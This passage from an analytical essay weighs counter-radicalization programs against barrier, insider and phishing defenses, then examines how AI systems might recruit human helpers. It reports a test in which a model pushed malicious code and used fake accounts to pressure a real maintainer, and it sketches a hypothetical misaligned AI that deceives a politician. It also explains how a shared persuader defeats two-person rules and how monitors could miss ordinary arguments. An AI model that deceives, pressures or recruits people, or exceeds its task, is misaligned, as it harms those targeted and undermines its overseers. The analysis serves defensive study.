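But the doors cost roughly as much per year as Prevent, so nearly all the difference comes from the size of the disaster. If a hijacking did only $100 million of damage, the doors would have to avert one every two and a half years, about the same rate required of Prevent. Hardening can also fail this kind of test. In another study, Stewart and Mueller calculated that there would have to be 1.6 to 3.3 otherwise successful attacks a year before anyone could be 90% sure that full-body airport scanners were worth the money.

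### Should the money follow the evidence?

Someone with a limited budget has good reasons to prefer the defense that researchers have measured. A proven program is less likely to be a complete waste, and measurement helps a defense improve. An airport can send an employee through the checkpoint with a fake gun, see whether the guards notice, and retrain them the same week. A mentor in a counter-radicalization program may not find out for seven years, or ever, that a client has fooled him. When nobody can check a program's results, the people running it can go on believing success rates that are wrong.

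But if ministers funded only defenses with good evaluations, they would end up protecting against attacks that are common and easy to count, and neglecting rare ones that could do more damage. The success of metal detectors against hijackers who wanted to fly to Havana fifty years ago is also a poor guide to whether a barrier outside a church would stop someone with a knife.

Prevention has one clear theoretical advantage over hardening because it shouldn't cause displacement. An attacker who encounters a checkpoint may choose a railway station instead, while someone who has lost interest in violence won't attack anything. Preventing someone from becoming an attacker is therefore worth more than diverting him to another target, but this benefit exists only if the mentoring works, and his recruiter may look for a replacement.

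There also isn't much money to move. Prevent's whole budget, spread over the 100,000 venues imagined earlier, would give each £387 a year. That seems unlikely to prevent more attacks than Prevent does, although nobody can rule it out.

On balance, the evidence supports buying barriers first wherever attackers have to pass through a few places and a barrier is cheap. Many targets can't be protected this way, which leaves a choice among prevention, emergency planning and police work, none of which has a record nearly as strong as the metal detector's. The effect of prevention programs is unknown, which is a better reason to keep them modest and pay to test them than to scrap them.

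### Designs that could narrow the gap

Terrorism is too rare to serve as an outcome measure, however well a study is designed. But researchers could still learn a lot about whether counter-radicalization programs change anything at all.

They could start by agreeing on intermediate outcomes, the changes that should come before a reduction in violence. Fink and colleagues reproduce a model that links a program's activities to its immediate, intermediate and final outcomes. For the man in the hijacking example, the immediate outcome might be that he keeps meeting his mentor, the intermediate one that he stops talking to the recruiter, and the final one that he doesn't hijack a plane.

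Trials that measure intermediate outcomes need far fewer people because those outcomes are more common. Suppose 10% of clients would otherwise get back in touch with a violent group within two years, and Channel halves that. A trial would need about 430 people in each arm, or less than a year's worth of people who consent. To detect a change in attitudes as large as the average effect of counter-narratives, it would need about 110 in each arm. This is probably why so many researchers measure attitudes.

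Programs that improve attitudes might not reduce violence. Glazzard and colleagues found that educational programs could improve young people's attitudes toward extremism, but that hardly anyone had linked this to less willingness to take part in violence. Behavior is a better outcome to measure because it is harder to fake than an opinion, but someone has to observe it. Anderson notes that MI5 uses automated methods to spot renewed activity by people it once investigated, and that nobody does this for people who have been through Prevent. Doing so would give evaluators a much better measure, but it would also put people under surveillance because they had accepted voluntary help, which might lead others to refuse it.

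Showing that a program works takes a comparison group as well as a good outcome. Anderson describes a RAND Europe evaluation of 38 cases in Prevent's program for people already involved in terrorism. It found that 39% had moved toward rejecting extremist beliefs and 58% had improved in attitude or motivation. Some of them might have changed anyway as they got older or left prison.

**Staggered introduction** creates a comparison group without permanently refusing anyone help. A government introduces a program in a few areas at a time, ideally in random order, and compares the areas that have it with those still waiting. Britain has had chances to do this with Dovetail, a version of Channel in which council employees took over much of the casework from police. It piloted Dovetail in nine areas in 2017 and later extended it to the whole of North West England. The Home Office's evaluation of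 the regional version found better case management and more use of mentors, but also tension between councils and police. It studied how the process ran, so it couldn't show whether clients did better.

Researchers could also check whether, after the cuts to priority funding that Merrick reports, referrals, consent rates or waiting times worsened more in the councils that lost money than in those that kept it. But officials presumably cut funding to the councils they considered safer, which would bias a simple comparison.

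**Comparing councils near the funding cutoff** reduces that bias. The Home Office ranks areas every year using measures such as hate crime, deprivation and the number of Prevent cases. The last council to get money and the first to miss out should be very similar, so any later difference between them is more likely to come from the funding. However, officials also consult local partners about the ranking, so it doesn't depend only on those measures, and few councils are close to the cutoff.

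Researchers could do the same with individuals. According to ASIS, panels discussed 2,159 cases in the year to September 2025 and adopted 1,810, leaving 349 that they didn't adopt that year. Some of those 349 people must have closely resembled people whose cases were adopted. The auditors worry that panels in different places decide inconsistently, but an evaluator could use this inconsistency. If two similar boys live in neighboring towns and only one panel adopts its boy's case, the other boy's outcome shows roughly what happens without Channel. The towns may differ in other ways, so this would work only with many such pairs and good records.

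Comparing two kinds of help may be easiest. When either kind seems suitable for a client, panels could randomly assign a mentor who discusses ideology or one who concentrates on work and family. Nobody would go without support, and the results would show which kind helps more, though not whether either is better than nothing. The East African study that tracked recruitment had a similar structure.

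The main test under way is the independent evaluation of Channel by the research company Ipsos and University College London. It draws on police case records, a survey of practitioners, and interviews with clients, panels and mentors. Anderson considers the plan thorough but doesn't expect it to capture long-term effects. Problems validating the questionnaires and obtaining consent have delayed the evaluation, and the final report is due by the end of 2026. Contracts Finder (2023), the government's register of public contracts, lists the Ipsos contract at £498,485, less than Prevent spends in five days.

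## What if the recruit already has access?

Barriers do little against a recruit who is already allowed through them, and the case for buying barriers first assumes that the attacker comes from outside. Guards, pilots and managers operate the barriers, and a recruiter can win over, threaten or trick any of them. To guard against this, organizations vet staff, limit access and require two people for dangerous steps. The evidence for these measures comes mostly from cases where they failed. The evidence on people who help an attacker by mistake is much better, and it favors changing the system over training the people.

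### The Germanwings crash

On March 24, 2015, the captain of a Germanwings flight from Barcelona to Düsseldorf left the cockpit. Within 30 seconds, the co-pilot set the autopilot to descend from 38,000 feet to 100 feet. According to the *Final Report* (2016) by the BEA, France's air accident investigators, the cockpit microphones then picked up the entry buzzer, interphone calls, knocking, a muffled voice asking for the door to be opened, and finally violent blows. The co-pilot never answered. Less than 11 minutes after the captain left, the plane crashed in the French Alps, killing all 150 people aboard.

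The door worked as designed. Airlines had installed cockpit doors like it after September 11, 2001, to withstand gunfire and grenade fragments, on the assumption that the danger would come from the cabin. BEA concluded, "A door cannot address a risk that could be present from both sides."

The co-pilot was an insider, but nobody had persuaded, paid or threatened him. He had a mental disorder with psychotic symptoms and decided to kill himself. His case shows that a barrier can protect an attacker who controls it, and the door would have held just as well if a terrorist group had sent him. The crash doesn't show how easily a recruiter could win over a pilot.

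The BEA recommended no change to cockpit doors. It considered designs that would let a locked-out pilot back in, such as fingerprint readers, but thought they would weaken security or add cost for little gain. It also judged, reasonably, that an attack from the cabin was the greater danger.

### Recruited and coerced insiders

Serving members of the Pakistani military who were working with al-Qaeda tried at least twice to assassinate Pervez Musharraf while he was president of Pakistan. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) includes these attempts in a collection of failures from armies, banks, spy agencies and other organizations, compiled to help managers of nuclear sites. Insiders carried out or helped with every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known.

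Insiders can also turn without an outside recruiter. In 1984, after Prime Minister Indira Gandhi of India ordered a crackdown on Sikh separatists, officials strengthened her security against attack from outside. Some suggested moving her Sikh bodyguards to the outer perimeter. She refused, saying she couldn't claim to be secular if she removed people from one community, and two of the guards killed her. Her objection was fair, since the proposal would have treated every Sikh guard as a suspect because of his religion.

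Criminals can also coerce loyal employees, and a background check can't reveal whether someone would open a vault to save his family. At the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland, opening the vault required two managers working together. In 2004, thieves dressed as police officers went to the homes of two managers, took their families hostage and made the men help steal £26 million. Prosecutors later charged one manager with taking part willingly, but he was acquitted.

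Bunn and Sagan also cite a database showing that guards committed 41% of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites. Hiring more guards therefore gives a recruiter more people to approach. But their guide deliberately collects failures, so it can't show how often insiders turn against their organizations or how many plots good procedures have stopped.

### Vetting

Vetting usually means checking people's records before giving them access, then watching for warning signs. A background check can't detect a recruitment that hasn't happened yet. Leonid Smirnov had worked at a Russian nuclear site for many years before he stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from it in 1992. Checks can also miss a betrayal already under way. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed lie detector tests while he was spying for Moscow.

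Catching warning signs after someone has access depends on colleagues who are willing to report them. Sharif Mobley worked at five American nuclear plants between 2002 and 2008. He called non-Muslim coworkers infidels and told fellow union members to look out if a holy war came. The rules required his coworkers to report suspicious behavior, but apparently none did. Authorities in Yemen arrested him in 2010 over alleged involvement in al-Qaeda.

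One study of computer sabotage by insiders found that 97% of the saboteurs had worried a supervisor or coworker beforehand. But the study started with known saboteurs, so it can't show how many harmless employees cause the same worries. If 500 people in a large company cause them each year and one is a saboteur, managers have the same problem as the police officers who sort Prevent referrals, because they must find one dangerous person among hundreds of harmless ones.

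Strict vetting can also encourage people to hide their problems. Germany's pilot certification relied on pilots to report their own illnesses. Two weeks before the Germanwings crash, a doctor diagnosed a possible psychosis in the co-pilot and recommended hospital treatment, but neither the co-pilot nor his doctors told the airline or the authorities. BEA thinks he probably feared losing his license, and he had no insurance against the loss of income. BEA recommended closer medical follow-up, support from fellow pilots, and ways to reduce the financial loss for pilots who lose their licenses.

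Helping people is more practical here than it is for Prevent, because an employer already knows who has access. In the sabotage study, 92% of cases followed a setback at work, such as a demotion or a dispute. Bunn and Sagan suggest handling complaints better and dealing with bosses who bully people. They consider these measures cheap, but acknowledge that nobody knows how much disgruntlement contributes to the most serious crimes.

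### Does anyone know whether insider defenses work?

Three other measures limit what a recruited insider can do. Limited access means giving keys and passwords only to people who need them. Separation of duties splits a task so that nobody can complete it alone, for example by having one employee order a dangerous chemical and another approve the purchase. The two-person rule is stricter and requires two people to be present and take part in the task.

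These precautions are sensible, but the evidence for them is mostly case studies and logic. *Seven Science-Based Commandments for Understanding and Countering Insider Threats* draws on 35 years of research into insiders, much of it from a US defense center, and reports progress on some types of threat and significant gaps on others.

Insider defenses are harder to test than an airport checkpoint, where an employee can try to carry a fake gun through. A realistic test could endanger the people running it, and staff who know about a test may behave differently. At Y-12, a US nuclear weapons site, the company that supplied the guards earned $2.2 million in bonuses for its performance in mock attacks. Investigators later found that its managers had told guards up to three weeks in advance which buildings the "attackers" would target. Point defenses are easier to measure than mentoring only if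 the people who run them don't control the measurement.

### The two-person rule

Three days after the Germanwings crash, Europe's aviation safety agency recommended that airlines keep at least two authorized people in the cockpit at all times. A flight attendant could then open the door for a locked-out captain, and the BEA thought another person's presence might interrupt a suicidal pilot's thinking. But the rule also gives one more person access to the cockpit, and that person could be dangerous too.

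A second person doesn't always prevent a crash. In 1982, a Japan Airlines captain pushed his plane's nose down just before landing while his co-pilot tried to pull it up, and 24 people died. A Royal Air Maroc captain deliberately crashed in 1994 with his co-pilot beside him. The bank vault rule was stronger because neither manager could open the vault alone, whereas one pilot can crash a plane unless the other physically stops him.

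Suppose 20 people have access to a dangerous material, and a recruiter has a 1% chance of winning over each of them. If each person's decision is independent of the others', the chances are:

- At least one recruit: 1 − 0.99²⁰ = 18.2%
- Exactly one recruit: 20 × 0.01 × 0.99¹⁹ = 16.5%
- At least two recruits: 18.2% − 16.5% = 1.7%

If one person can take the material alone, the organization has an 18% chance of employing someone who would. Requiring two people is a simple procedure that cuts the risk to 1.7%. Limiting access to five people instead of 20 lowers the chance of at least one recruit to 4.9%, and of at least two to 0.1%.

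The 1.7% figure applies only if two recruits can arrange to work together. Managers could make this harder by choosing a random pair each day, so that any two people out of 20 would work together once every 190 days on average. But this would mostly delay recruits who are willing to wait, because over a year of 250 working days they would have a 73% chance of sharing at least one shift.

### When one persuader works on everyone

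The calculation treats the 20 decisions as independent. That makes sense if each person has a private reason to turn, such as gambling debts, but not if the same persuader is talking to all of them. An argument or offer that works on one person is more likely to work on colleagues with the same job, employer and complaints.

Suppose a persuader has only one method, and there is a 5% chance that it suits this workplace. If it does, each person has a 20% chance of being recruited; if it doesn't, nobody is recruited. Each person's overall chance is still 1% (5% of 20%). The table compares this case with independent decisions and with a persuader who is five times as good.

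| Assumption | At least one recruit | At least two recruits |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, 1% each | 18.2% | 1.7% |
| Independent, 5% each | 64.2% | 26.4% |
| One shared method, 1% each on average | 4.9% | 4.7% |

With the shared method, the chance of getting any recruit is lower than before, but the chance of getting two almost triples. The two-person rule now hardly helps, because a persuader who can get one recruit can nearly always get another. The table's middle row shows a separate weakness, which is that making the persuader five times as effective raises the chance of two recruits about fifteenfold.

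Real insiders don't always decide independently either. Indira Gandhi's two killers were both Sikhs at a time of Sikh anger over a crackdown, and the same gang threatened both Northern Bank managers. Conspiracies made up about 10% of the crimes in one database that Bunn and Sagan cite. Yet in a survey of nuclear security experts, none rated a group of insiders as a highly credible threat.

A human recruiter rarely has time to befriend an entire staff. An AI system could hold 20 long conversations at once and use what it learned from each refusal in the next attempt. But approaching more people also makes it more likely that someone will report the recruiter. If each of the 20 has a 10% chance of reporting the approach, there is an 88% chance that at least one will. That figure assumes the employees' chances of reporting are independent, and they may not be, since a method that seems like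 ordinary friendship to one employee may seem that way to all of them.

Two people who share an office, a boss and a chatbot provide less protection than the simple calculation suggests. Organizations can make it harder to recruit both by choosing the second person from a different department or employer, and by not revealing in advance who it will be.

### Phishing

Phishing means sending fake messages to get people to click a harmful link or give away a password. It is so common that researchers can run large experiments on it, and they can directly compare training people with changing the system they use.

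*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports the strongest test of training, a trial at the University of California San Diego's health system. It analyzes eight months of simulated phishing attacks on more than 19,500 employees. The health system randomly assigned employees to one of four kinds of training or to a control group. Employees in a training group who clicked a fake link immediately saw a lesson, while those in the control group saw an ordinary error page.

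Training lowered the odds of clicking by 9.5%, and the trained groups' failure rate was on average only 1.7 percentage points lower. The choice of message mattered far more. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a fake notice about their Outlook password, compared with 30.8% for one about vacation policy. By the end, 56% of employees had clicked at least once. How recently they had taken the separate annual security course made no detectable difference.

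More than half of the lesson sessions ended within ten seconds, and people completed only 24% of them. Employees who finished an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of clicking afterward than those who received one but didn't finish it. That might mean the lessons work when people pay attention, or that conscientious employees are more likely to finish them.

Other experiments are no more encouraging about training. In *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), half of the participants could see training after falling for a fake email. In that half, 801 people clicked on two or more emails, compared with 647 in the other half. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024) found a benefit but attributes it to the regular reminder that phishing exists rather than to the lessons. It concludes that people fall for phishing because they aren't paying attention, not because they lack knowledge. Experts still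 disagree about whether better training could work, and *Beyond the Click* (Dawkins and Haney, 2026) calls the subject "hotly-debated".

### Security keys

A hardware security key is a small device that an employee uses to log in. It works only on the website where the employee registered it, so it won't log anyone in through a fake page, however convincing. The employee also can't read the key's secret out to a caller, as he could with a code sent by text message.

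In July 2022, attackers texted at least 76 employees of the internet company Cloudflare in less than a minute, with a link to a copy of the company's login page. According to Cloudflare (2022), three employees entered their passwords, and the attackers tried to use them but couldn't get past the security keys. If training had reduced the number of victims by the same proportion as in San Diego, about 2.7 people would have been fooled instead of three, and without the keys, one stolen password could have been enough to let the attackers in.

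Google told KrebsOnSecurity (2018), a security news site, that attackers had not phished any of its more than 85,000 employees since it began requiring security keys in early 2017. A basic key cost $20 at the time. Google's *New research* (2019), a year-long study with two universities, found that text-message codes blocked 76% of targeted attacks and prompts on a user's phone blocked 90%. No one who used only security keys fell for targeted phishing during the study.

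None of this evidence comes from a randomized trial of keys. People who choose to use them may be more careful than others, and both companies had an interest in reporting good results. But the difference is large, and the way keys work explains it. Ho and colleagues also think organizations with limited money would probably do better to spend it on technical defenses like these than on training.

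Attackers have adapted by moving from the login to the procedure for issuing new credentials, which still relies on a person's judgment. Bordjiba (2026), in *Vishing actors target Entra passkey enrollment*, describes criminals who phone employees and target the moment when the employees set up a passkey, a login method similar to a security key.

Employees can also help after an attack has begun by reporting it. Cloudflare's staff started reporting the messages within about a minute, and the company warned everyone eight minutes later. It encourages reports even though more than 90% are false alarms, and it didn't reprimand the three people who gave away their passwords. The San Diego trial didn't measure whether training makes people report faster, so its results don't rule that out.

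### How phishing differs from recruitment

In both phishing and mass recruitment, the attacker can contact thousands of people cheaply and needs only a few to respond. Phishing also resembles recruitment by deception, where the helper doesn't know what he is helping with.

Phishing is a poor comparison for persuasion because a click takes a second, while someone who is slowly becoming loyal to a cause or a chatbot has weeks to reconsider, talk to a friend or remember a warning. Training that fails against a moment of inattention might work better against gradual persuasion, but we can't learn that from trials of phishing training.

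Security keys are also much weaker against willing helpers. They protect an employee who is tricked into logging in to a fake website. An employee who wants to help the attacker can plug in his key, log in and copy the files himself. Stopping him requires limits on what his account can reach, or a second person whom the same recruiter hasn't won over.

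## How could AI systems recruit people, and what has been seen?

An employee may copy files for an attacker out of love, fear, need for money, or belief in the attacker's cause, or without knowing that this helps the attacker. AI systems could get help in all of these ways. In experiments, chatbots have changed people's opinions more effectively than expert human persuaders. Some users have spent weeks promoting a chatbot's persona without pay, and AI agents can hire people for errands through a website. But there is no publicly known case of a misaligned AI recruiting people for a plan of its own.

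### Five kinds of helper

In the hijacking example, an AI system trying to get a knife onto the plane could have any of five kinds of helper carry it.

| Helper | Why he carries the knife | What CVE has to offer |
|---|---|---|
| Convinced | He has come to believe in the cause | Counter-narratives, mentoring, theological guidance |
| Attached | He loves the chatbot and wants to please it | Some mentoring and social support |
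| Paid | He gets $500 | Perhaps job training |
| Pressured | The chatbot threatens to publish his secrets | Almost nothing |
| Unwitting | He thinks it is a birthday present | Nothing |

Countering violent extremism (CVE) programs were designed for convinced helpers. They can also help people who resemble attached helpers, such as Bjørgo's "fellow travellers", who follow their friends into a militant group. A mentor might give a lonely person other company, but none of the evaluations described earlier tested this with someone attached to an AI system. The other three kinds of helper don't need to hold extremist beliefs, so a program that changes beliefs has little to change in them.

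A person can also move from one kind of recruit to another. A traveler who carries a sealed parcel for money is both paid and unwitting. If he later finds out what was in it, the AI system could threaten to report him unless he carries another.

### Changing minds

Researchers have studied persuasion far more than the other routes. In a typical experiment, a participant rates a political statement from 0 to 100, chats with a language model instructed to change his mind, and rates the statement again. A control group has no persuasive conversation. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, did this with 76,977 people, 19 models and 707 political issues.

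Models told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by about 8.3 points, while those told to present plenty of facts and evidence moved them by almost 11, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, report that the most persuasive setup, which added special training and personalized messages, could shift opinions by an estimated 16 points, and by 26 among people who initially disagreed. But when researchers told GPT-4o to concentrate on facts, the accurate share of its claims fell from roughly 80% to 60%.

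Opinions about presidential candidates are harder to move. Before the 2024 US election, Lin and colleagues had 2,306 Americans chat with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the model's candidate rose by two or three points out of 100, and about a third of that increase remained a month later. The effect is small, but Vargiu and Nai put the usual effect of political advertising on votes at less than one percentage point. Scientific American reports that the same team found larger shifts in Canada and Poland. The team also found shifts of more than ten points on a Massachusetts ballot measure about psychedelic drugs, probably because fewer people had firm views on it. Nature Asia's *Chatbots may influence voting intentions* (2025) notes that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, which may have put them on guard but also means they had agreed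 to listen.

AI systems are more persuasive than expert humans in text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several groups of people across 18,978 conversations. One group was 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved opinions, compared with a chat about a neutral topic.

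| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Among people who had opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups.

The AI's advantage seems to come from supplying more arguments, some of them false, rather than from any hypnotic skill. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had practiced against it. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate ones.

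Most of the change didn't last. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. But a companion chatbot can talk to someone every day, and these experiments tested a single conversation of a few minutes, so they don't show whether the effect of repeated conversations would fade as much.

Manipulative tactics may not make an AI system much more persuasive. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some participants talked to the model, and others read cards that argued for one side. When the researchers told the model to manipulate people, 30.3% of its replies about public policy contained tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt. When they gave it a hidden goal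 without telling it to use those tactics, 8.8% of its replies did. Both versions changed views on policy more than the cards did, with no significant difference between them. On investments and health, telling the model to manipulate people sometimes made it more effective. A monitor that looked only for threats and guilt trips could miss an AI system that recruits people with ordinary arguments.

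### From a changed opinion to a costly act

Recruitment requires people to act, and a changed opinion doesn't reliably lead to action. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults. AI models tried to persuade them to sign real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare, by entering their names and email addresses on a website. Compared with a neutral chat, the persuasive conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

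Across 15 combinations of model and instructions, how much the conversations changed opinions had almost no correlation (0.05) with how many extra signatures they produced. Supplying information about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures. Opinions changed mostly among people who hadn't supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. An AI recruiter would therefore probably do better to find sympathizers and persuade them to act than to convert opponents.

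The study of debaters and canvassers also tested donations by giving participants a £1 bonus and letting them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for talking to a professional canvasser, even though the canvassers came from a firm that had spent years raising money for that charity. When participants made a new donation decision about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

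These experiments provide very little evidence about whether a chatbot could persuade someone to set fire to a building or steal from an employer, and no ethics board would approve a trial to find out. Signing a petition takes a minute, and the donors were giving away pennies they had only just received. Someone who commits arson or theft can lose their job and their freedom, and they have time to change their mind between agreeing and acting. The researchers also paid people to take part, whereas an AI system would first have to get strangers to stay in the conversation.

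But the trials measure averages, and a recruiter may need only a few people. Suppose that one person in 100,000, an invented figure, would commit a serious crime after a persuasive conversation. In a trial with 15,000 people, there would be an 86% chance that nobody did. An AI system that held ten million such conversations, each with a different person, would find about 100 helpers, although many of the others might report it.

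### Attachment

On Christmas Day 2021, a 19-year-old named Jaswant Singh Chail got into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow and told a police officer he was there to kill the Queen. In the weeks before, he had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with Sarai, a companion he created in the chatbot app Replika. When he told it he was an assassin, it replied that it was impressed. In 2023 a judge sentenced him to nine years.

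The chatbot, Sarai, may have strengthened his resolve, but it didn't recruit him. The plan was his own, and nobody directed the chatbot to encourage him. He wanted revenge for a 1919 massacre by British troops in India, and he had already applied for jobs that might bring him close to the royal family. He was also psychotic by the time he reached the castle. Sarai was primitive by today's standards and tended to agree with whatever its user wrote.

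In 2025 some chatbot users began working on behalf of the chatbot. *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, a forum post by Adele Lopez, describes people, most of them users of OpenAI's GPT-4o, who believed they had awakened a conscious persona. They published its manifestos, built websites and forums for it, and shared prompts designed to bring out similar personas for other users. Some pasted messages back and forth so that two personas could talk. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* estimates that about 30% of cases led to a project of this kind.

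There is no sign that anyone directed this. Lopez compares the personas to biological parasites, which can exploit a host without intending to. If a persona happens to get its users to promote it, more people will encounter it, whether or not the model has a goal. Lopez searched for these accounts, mainly on Reddit, so the post can't show how common they are. It describes many of them as fairly harmless. Heavy drug use, mental illness and an interest in mysticism were among the strongest predictors of who was affected. Still, what users did for the personas took real effort, and many of them didn't seem like people who would normally take on such a project.

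Other people defended GPT-4o without claiming to have awakened it. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o for most ChatGPT users. Thousands of people protested, many under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI brought the model back within days. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analyzed 1,482 posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and about 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks.

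OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, after about two weeks' notice. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts from the whole campaign and found that users also objected to how the company had made its decisions. Much of this was ordinary consumer complaint, and neither study describes GPT-4o as organizing it. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) relays one researcher's warning that an emotionally attuned model can lead its users to oppose its removal. A company that had to withdraw a dangerous model might face the same resistance, even if the model had never asked anyone for help. But the campaign only delayed the retirement, and the posts that Lai analyzed came from just 381 accounts.

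### Payment

RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents hire people. An agent can use the site through a programming interface, and the site holds payment in escrow. RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task* suggests sending someone to inspect a storefront, collect a package or document an event. The site advertises more than 787,000 profiles, but a profile shows only that someone signed up, not that an agent ever hired them.

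*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) argues that such sites remove an obstacle for criminals, who used to have to find accomplices through dark-web forums, encrypted messages or personal contacts. Early measurements found that people were already abusing RentAHuman. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) cautions that researchers need to repeat these measurements on other platforms and over time before anyone can say how common the abuse is. So far, the known risk comes from the people who run the agents rather than from agents pursuing their own plans.

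The same paper notes that filters on these sites have to check how harmless-looking tasks fit together. Suppose an agent pays one person to photograph the back door of a warehouse, another to collect a package, and a third to leave the package by the door. None of them would have a reason to refuse, and a filter that checked each task separately would approve all three.

Russia's agents and proxies have set the nearest human precedent by using messaging apps to hire people in Europe for single acts of sabotage. In March 2024, men set fire to a warehouse in Leyton, east London, that held aid and satellite equipment for Ukraine. Dylan Earl, a 20-year-old Briton, had arranged the attack over Telegram with a contact from the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary force. He found other men to carry it out and stayed away himself. Two months later, a Ukrainian teenager planted a firebomb in an Ikea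 store in Vilnius. Lithuanian prosecutors said his handlers had promised him €10,000 and a BMW.

The teenager probably didn't act out of support for Russia, since he was a citizen of the country it had invaded. These cases show that strangers online can get people to commit arson, which the persuasion trials can't show. Earl's contact needed an account and a promise of money, and an AI agent could supply both.

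The comparison has limits. Russia's intelligence services have experienced staff and plenty of money, and their officers are safe from arrest at home. Many of the amateurs they hired did poor work and ended up in prison, but that matters less to a distant recruiter than to a gang, because the recruiter can replace them.

### Pressure and deception

The clearest example of an AI system pressuring a stranger comes from a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models. The institute was testing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, with internet access on and safeguards against hacking off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that no harm resulted. When its researchers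 replayed the scenario, telling the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test did not make it attack less often.

Human attackers had already shown that this method can work. XZ Utils is a compression tool that many Linux systems rely on. In the spring of 2022, accounts that were probably fake complained to its overworked volunteer maintainer about slow progress. He gave more control to a helpful newcomer, who added a hidden backdoor in early 2024. An engineer discovered it that year. The maintainer didn't know about the attacker's aims or share them, but he was tired and other people seemed to be losing patience with him.

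In another case reported in October 2026, OpenAI said it had banned accounts linked to a Russian influence operation that ran a front research center in Latin America. The center's local staff apparently didn't know whom they were working for, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026), an article in the cybersecurity news site The Record. The operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents. People directed the AI, and nothing in the article suggests that ChatGPT recruited the staff. But someone who takes a research job has no reason to think of himself as a recruit, so a lesson about extremist recruiters would hardly have helped him.

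### Has a misaligned AI recruited anyone?

No publicly known case shows a misaligned AI recruiting people for a plan of its own. The institute's test comes closest, because the model tried to make a real person serve its purposes by a method its testers don't appear to have asked for. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". But the model was working on a task people had given it, and it was trying to get past the maintainer, not to gain a lasting helper. The chatbot personas come next, because their users did things that helped the personas spread, but this could happen without any plan.

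The lack of cases is some evidence that this kind of recruitment is rare or hasn't happened. Clumsy attempts would probably have come to light, because users like to post strange conversations and AI companies can search their records. A careful attempt might be harder to detect, because someone who loves a chatbot may want to protect it, and someone who has unknowingly run an errand for one wouldn't know to report it.

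### Would powerful AI be extremely persuasive?

Today's chatbots may be a poor guide to what later systems could do. The forum post *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that a salesman with a clever pitch is the wrong model for AI persuasion. It considers AI systems that do every remote job better than people, and describes a hypothetical busy politician whose AI system has given him excellent advice for months. One day it tells him, falsely, that a longtime adviser is undermining him. A think-tank report and many emails from constituents seem to confirm the claim, but AI systems wrote or amplified them. When he asks for the case against the claim, the AI gives him the weakest arguments available.

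He believes the lie because trusting the AI has always worked out well for him and because it controls much of what he reads. The post predicts that such a system would get most people to do slightly crazy things, like distrusting a loyal colleague, and argues that this would be enough. It doesn't argue that an AI could persuade people of anything at all. Politicians who refused to trust the AI would work more slowly and might lose out to rivals who trusted it.

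Skeptics reply that such a system would be much like a human technical adviser. Advisers often exaggerate the threats in their own field or have political biases, but leaders know this and discount what they hear. Bad advice has caused plenty of trouble without destroying democracies. On this view, AI advice becomes a catastrophic danger only if events become too fast or complicated for leaders to follow, even with help from rival advisers, and they have to defer to the AI.

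Some evidence supports the skeptics. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT was less able to talk people out of economic misconceptions when they thought it was politically biased. A skeptic quoted in *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that societies, unlike software, notice new tricks and push back. One commenter on that post doubts that superhuman persuasion will come soon, because evolution has been improving people's ability to persuade one another for a very long time. The debater study has since weakened that argument, at least for conversations in text.

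But a human adviser can't brief every minister at once, summarize all their documents and draft their replies. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether leaders will keep independent ways to check what an AI tells them. The persuasion trials can't settle it because they tested short conversations between strangers, not advice from someone who had been right for a year. They give little reason to expect an AI that can talk anyone into anything. The more plausible danger is an AI that people trust because it has been reliable. That trust would matter most among insiders, who can do the most damage with a single decision.

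## Can recruitment be stopped at the recruiter?

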